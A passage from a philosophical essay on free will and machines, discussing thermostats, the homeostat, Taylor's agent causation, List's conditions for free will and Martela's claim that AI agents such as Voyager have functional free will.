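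A thermostat's setting and the room's temperature always determine whether the furnace should run. The homeostat's response to a push also depends on the position of its switches, which depends on earlier pushes. Von Foerster called such machines non-trivial and pointed out that an observer may be unable to work out their rules from their behaviour. But the rules still determine what the machine does next. A man deciding whether to give up his job to look after his mother may find no rule that settles what he should do. That is a good reason to say the decision is his to make, but his upbringing might still determine what he decides.

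### The agent as a cause

Richard Taylor, who criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues in 1950, later defended a view that avoids both chance and determinism. In *Action and Purpose* (1966) he held that the agent causes a free act, not an event or state inside the agent. When a woman freely raises her arm, she causes it to rise, and nothing causes her to do so. On this view, her act is not an accident, because she brought it about, and it is not the result of earlier events.

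If Taylor is right, a thermostat is not free, however good its feedback is. The bending of a metal strip fully explains why the switch closes, without the thermostat as a further cause. The movements of the homeostat's magnets and switches explain its behaviour just as completely. A person would be different only if the events in her brain did not fully explain her movements. This is why Libet's disputed claim that the brain begins an act before the person is aware of deciding threatens Taylor's view more than Dennett's.

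Taylor admitted that his idea of agency was strange. C. D. Broad had already raised a difficulty with this kind of idea in 1934. A woman who raises her arm at noon also existed at eleven, so her existence alone can't explain why her arm rose when it did. If her decision at noon explains the timing, then an event is at least part of the cause. Taylor's theory also gives an observer no way to recognise a free act. Two people might make the same movements with the same brain activity, even though only one of them is acting as an agent in Taylor's sense.

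### Functional free will

Two philosophers have recently argued that some AI systems could have free will by standards that don't require souls or uncaused acts. One of them, Christian List, proposed three conditions for free will in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019): the system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities, and its intentions must control its actions. In *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?* (2025), he argues that a machine could meet all three.

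List finds alternatives in a deterministic world by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose the same psychological state can exist as either of two physical states, one leading to ordering tea and the other to ordering coffee. At the physical level, each state has only one possible future. But a psychologist who knows only the psychological state has to allow for both orders, and List thinks the psychological level is the correct one for questions about free will. An incompatibilist will answer that the person was always in one of the two physical states, and that the other possibility exists only in the less detailed description. List replies that psychological explanations describe real features of the world, so the possibilities at that level are real too.

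A thermostat described vaguely enough could have alternatives in List's sense, but it fails his first condition for free will because treating it as an intentional agent adds nothing to an engineer's explanation. The homeostat probably fails for the same reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, Frank Martela (2025) uses similar conditions and concludes that some AI agents already have what he calls functional free will. One of his examples is Voyager, a 2023 program that used a large language model to play the computer game Minecraft. It proposed tasks for itself, wrote code to carry them out, read the game's error messages and stored the code that worked. Martela thinks that people can't understand or predict such an agent without assuming that it has goals, faces options and controls what it does.

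Voyager used feedback constantly, but Martela's case depends just as much on the program's ability to set itself new tasks and choose between them. An opponent can accept all this and still deny that a useful way of predicting a program shows it to be free. Voyager's programmers also set its overall goal, which was to discover as many different things as possible. It could choose to look for iron or build a furnace, but it had no way to decide to pursue a different goal.
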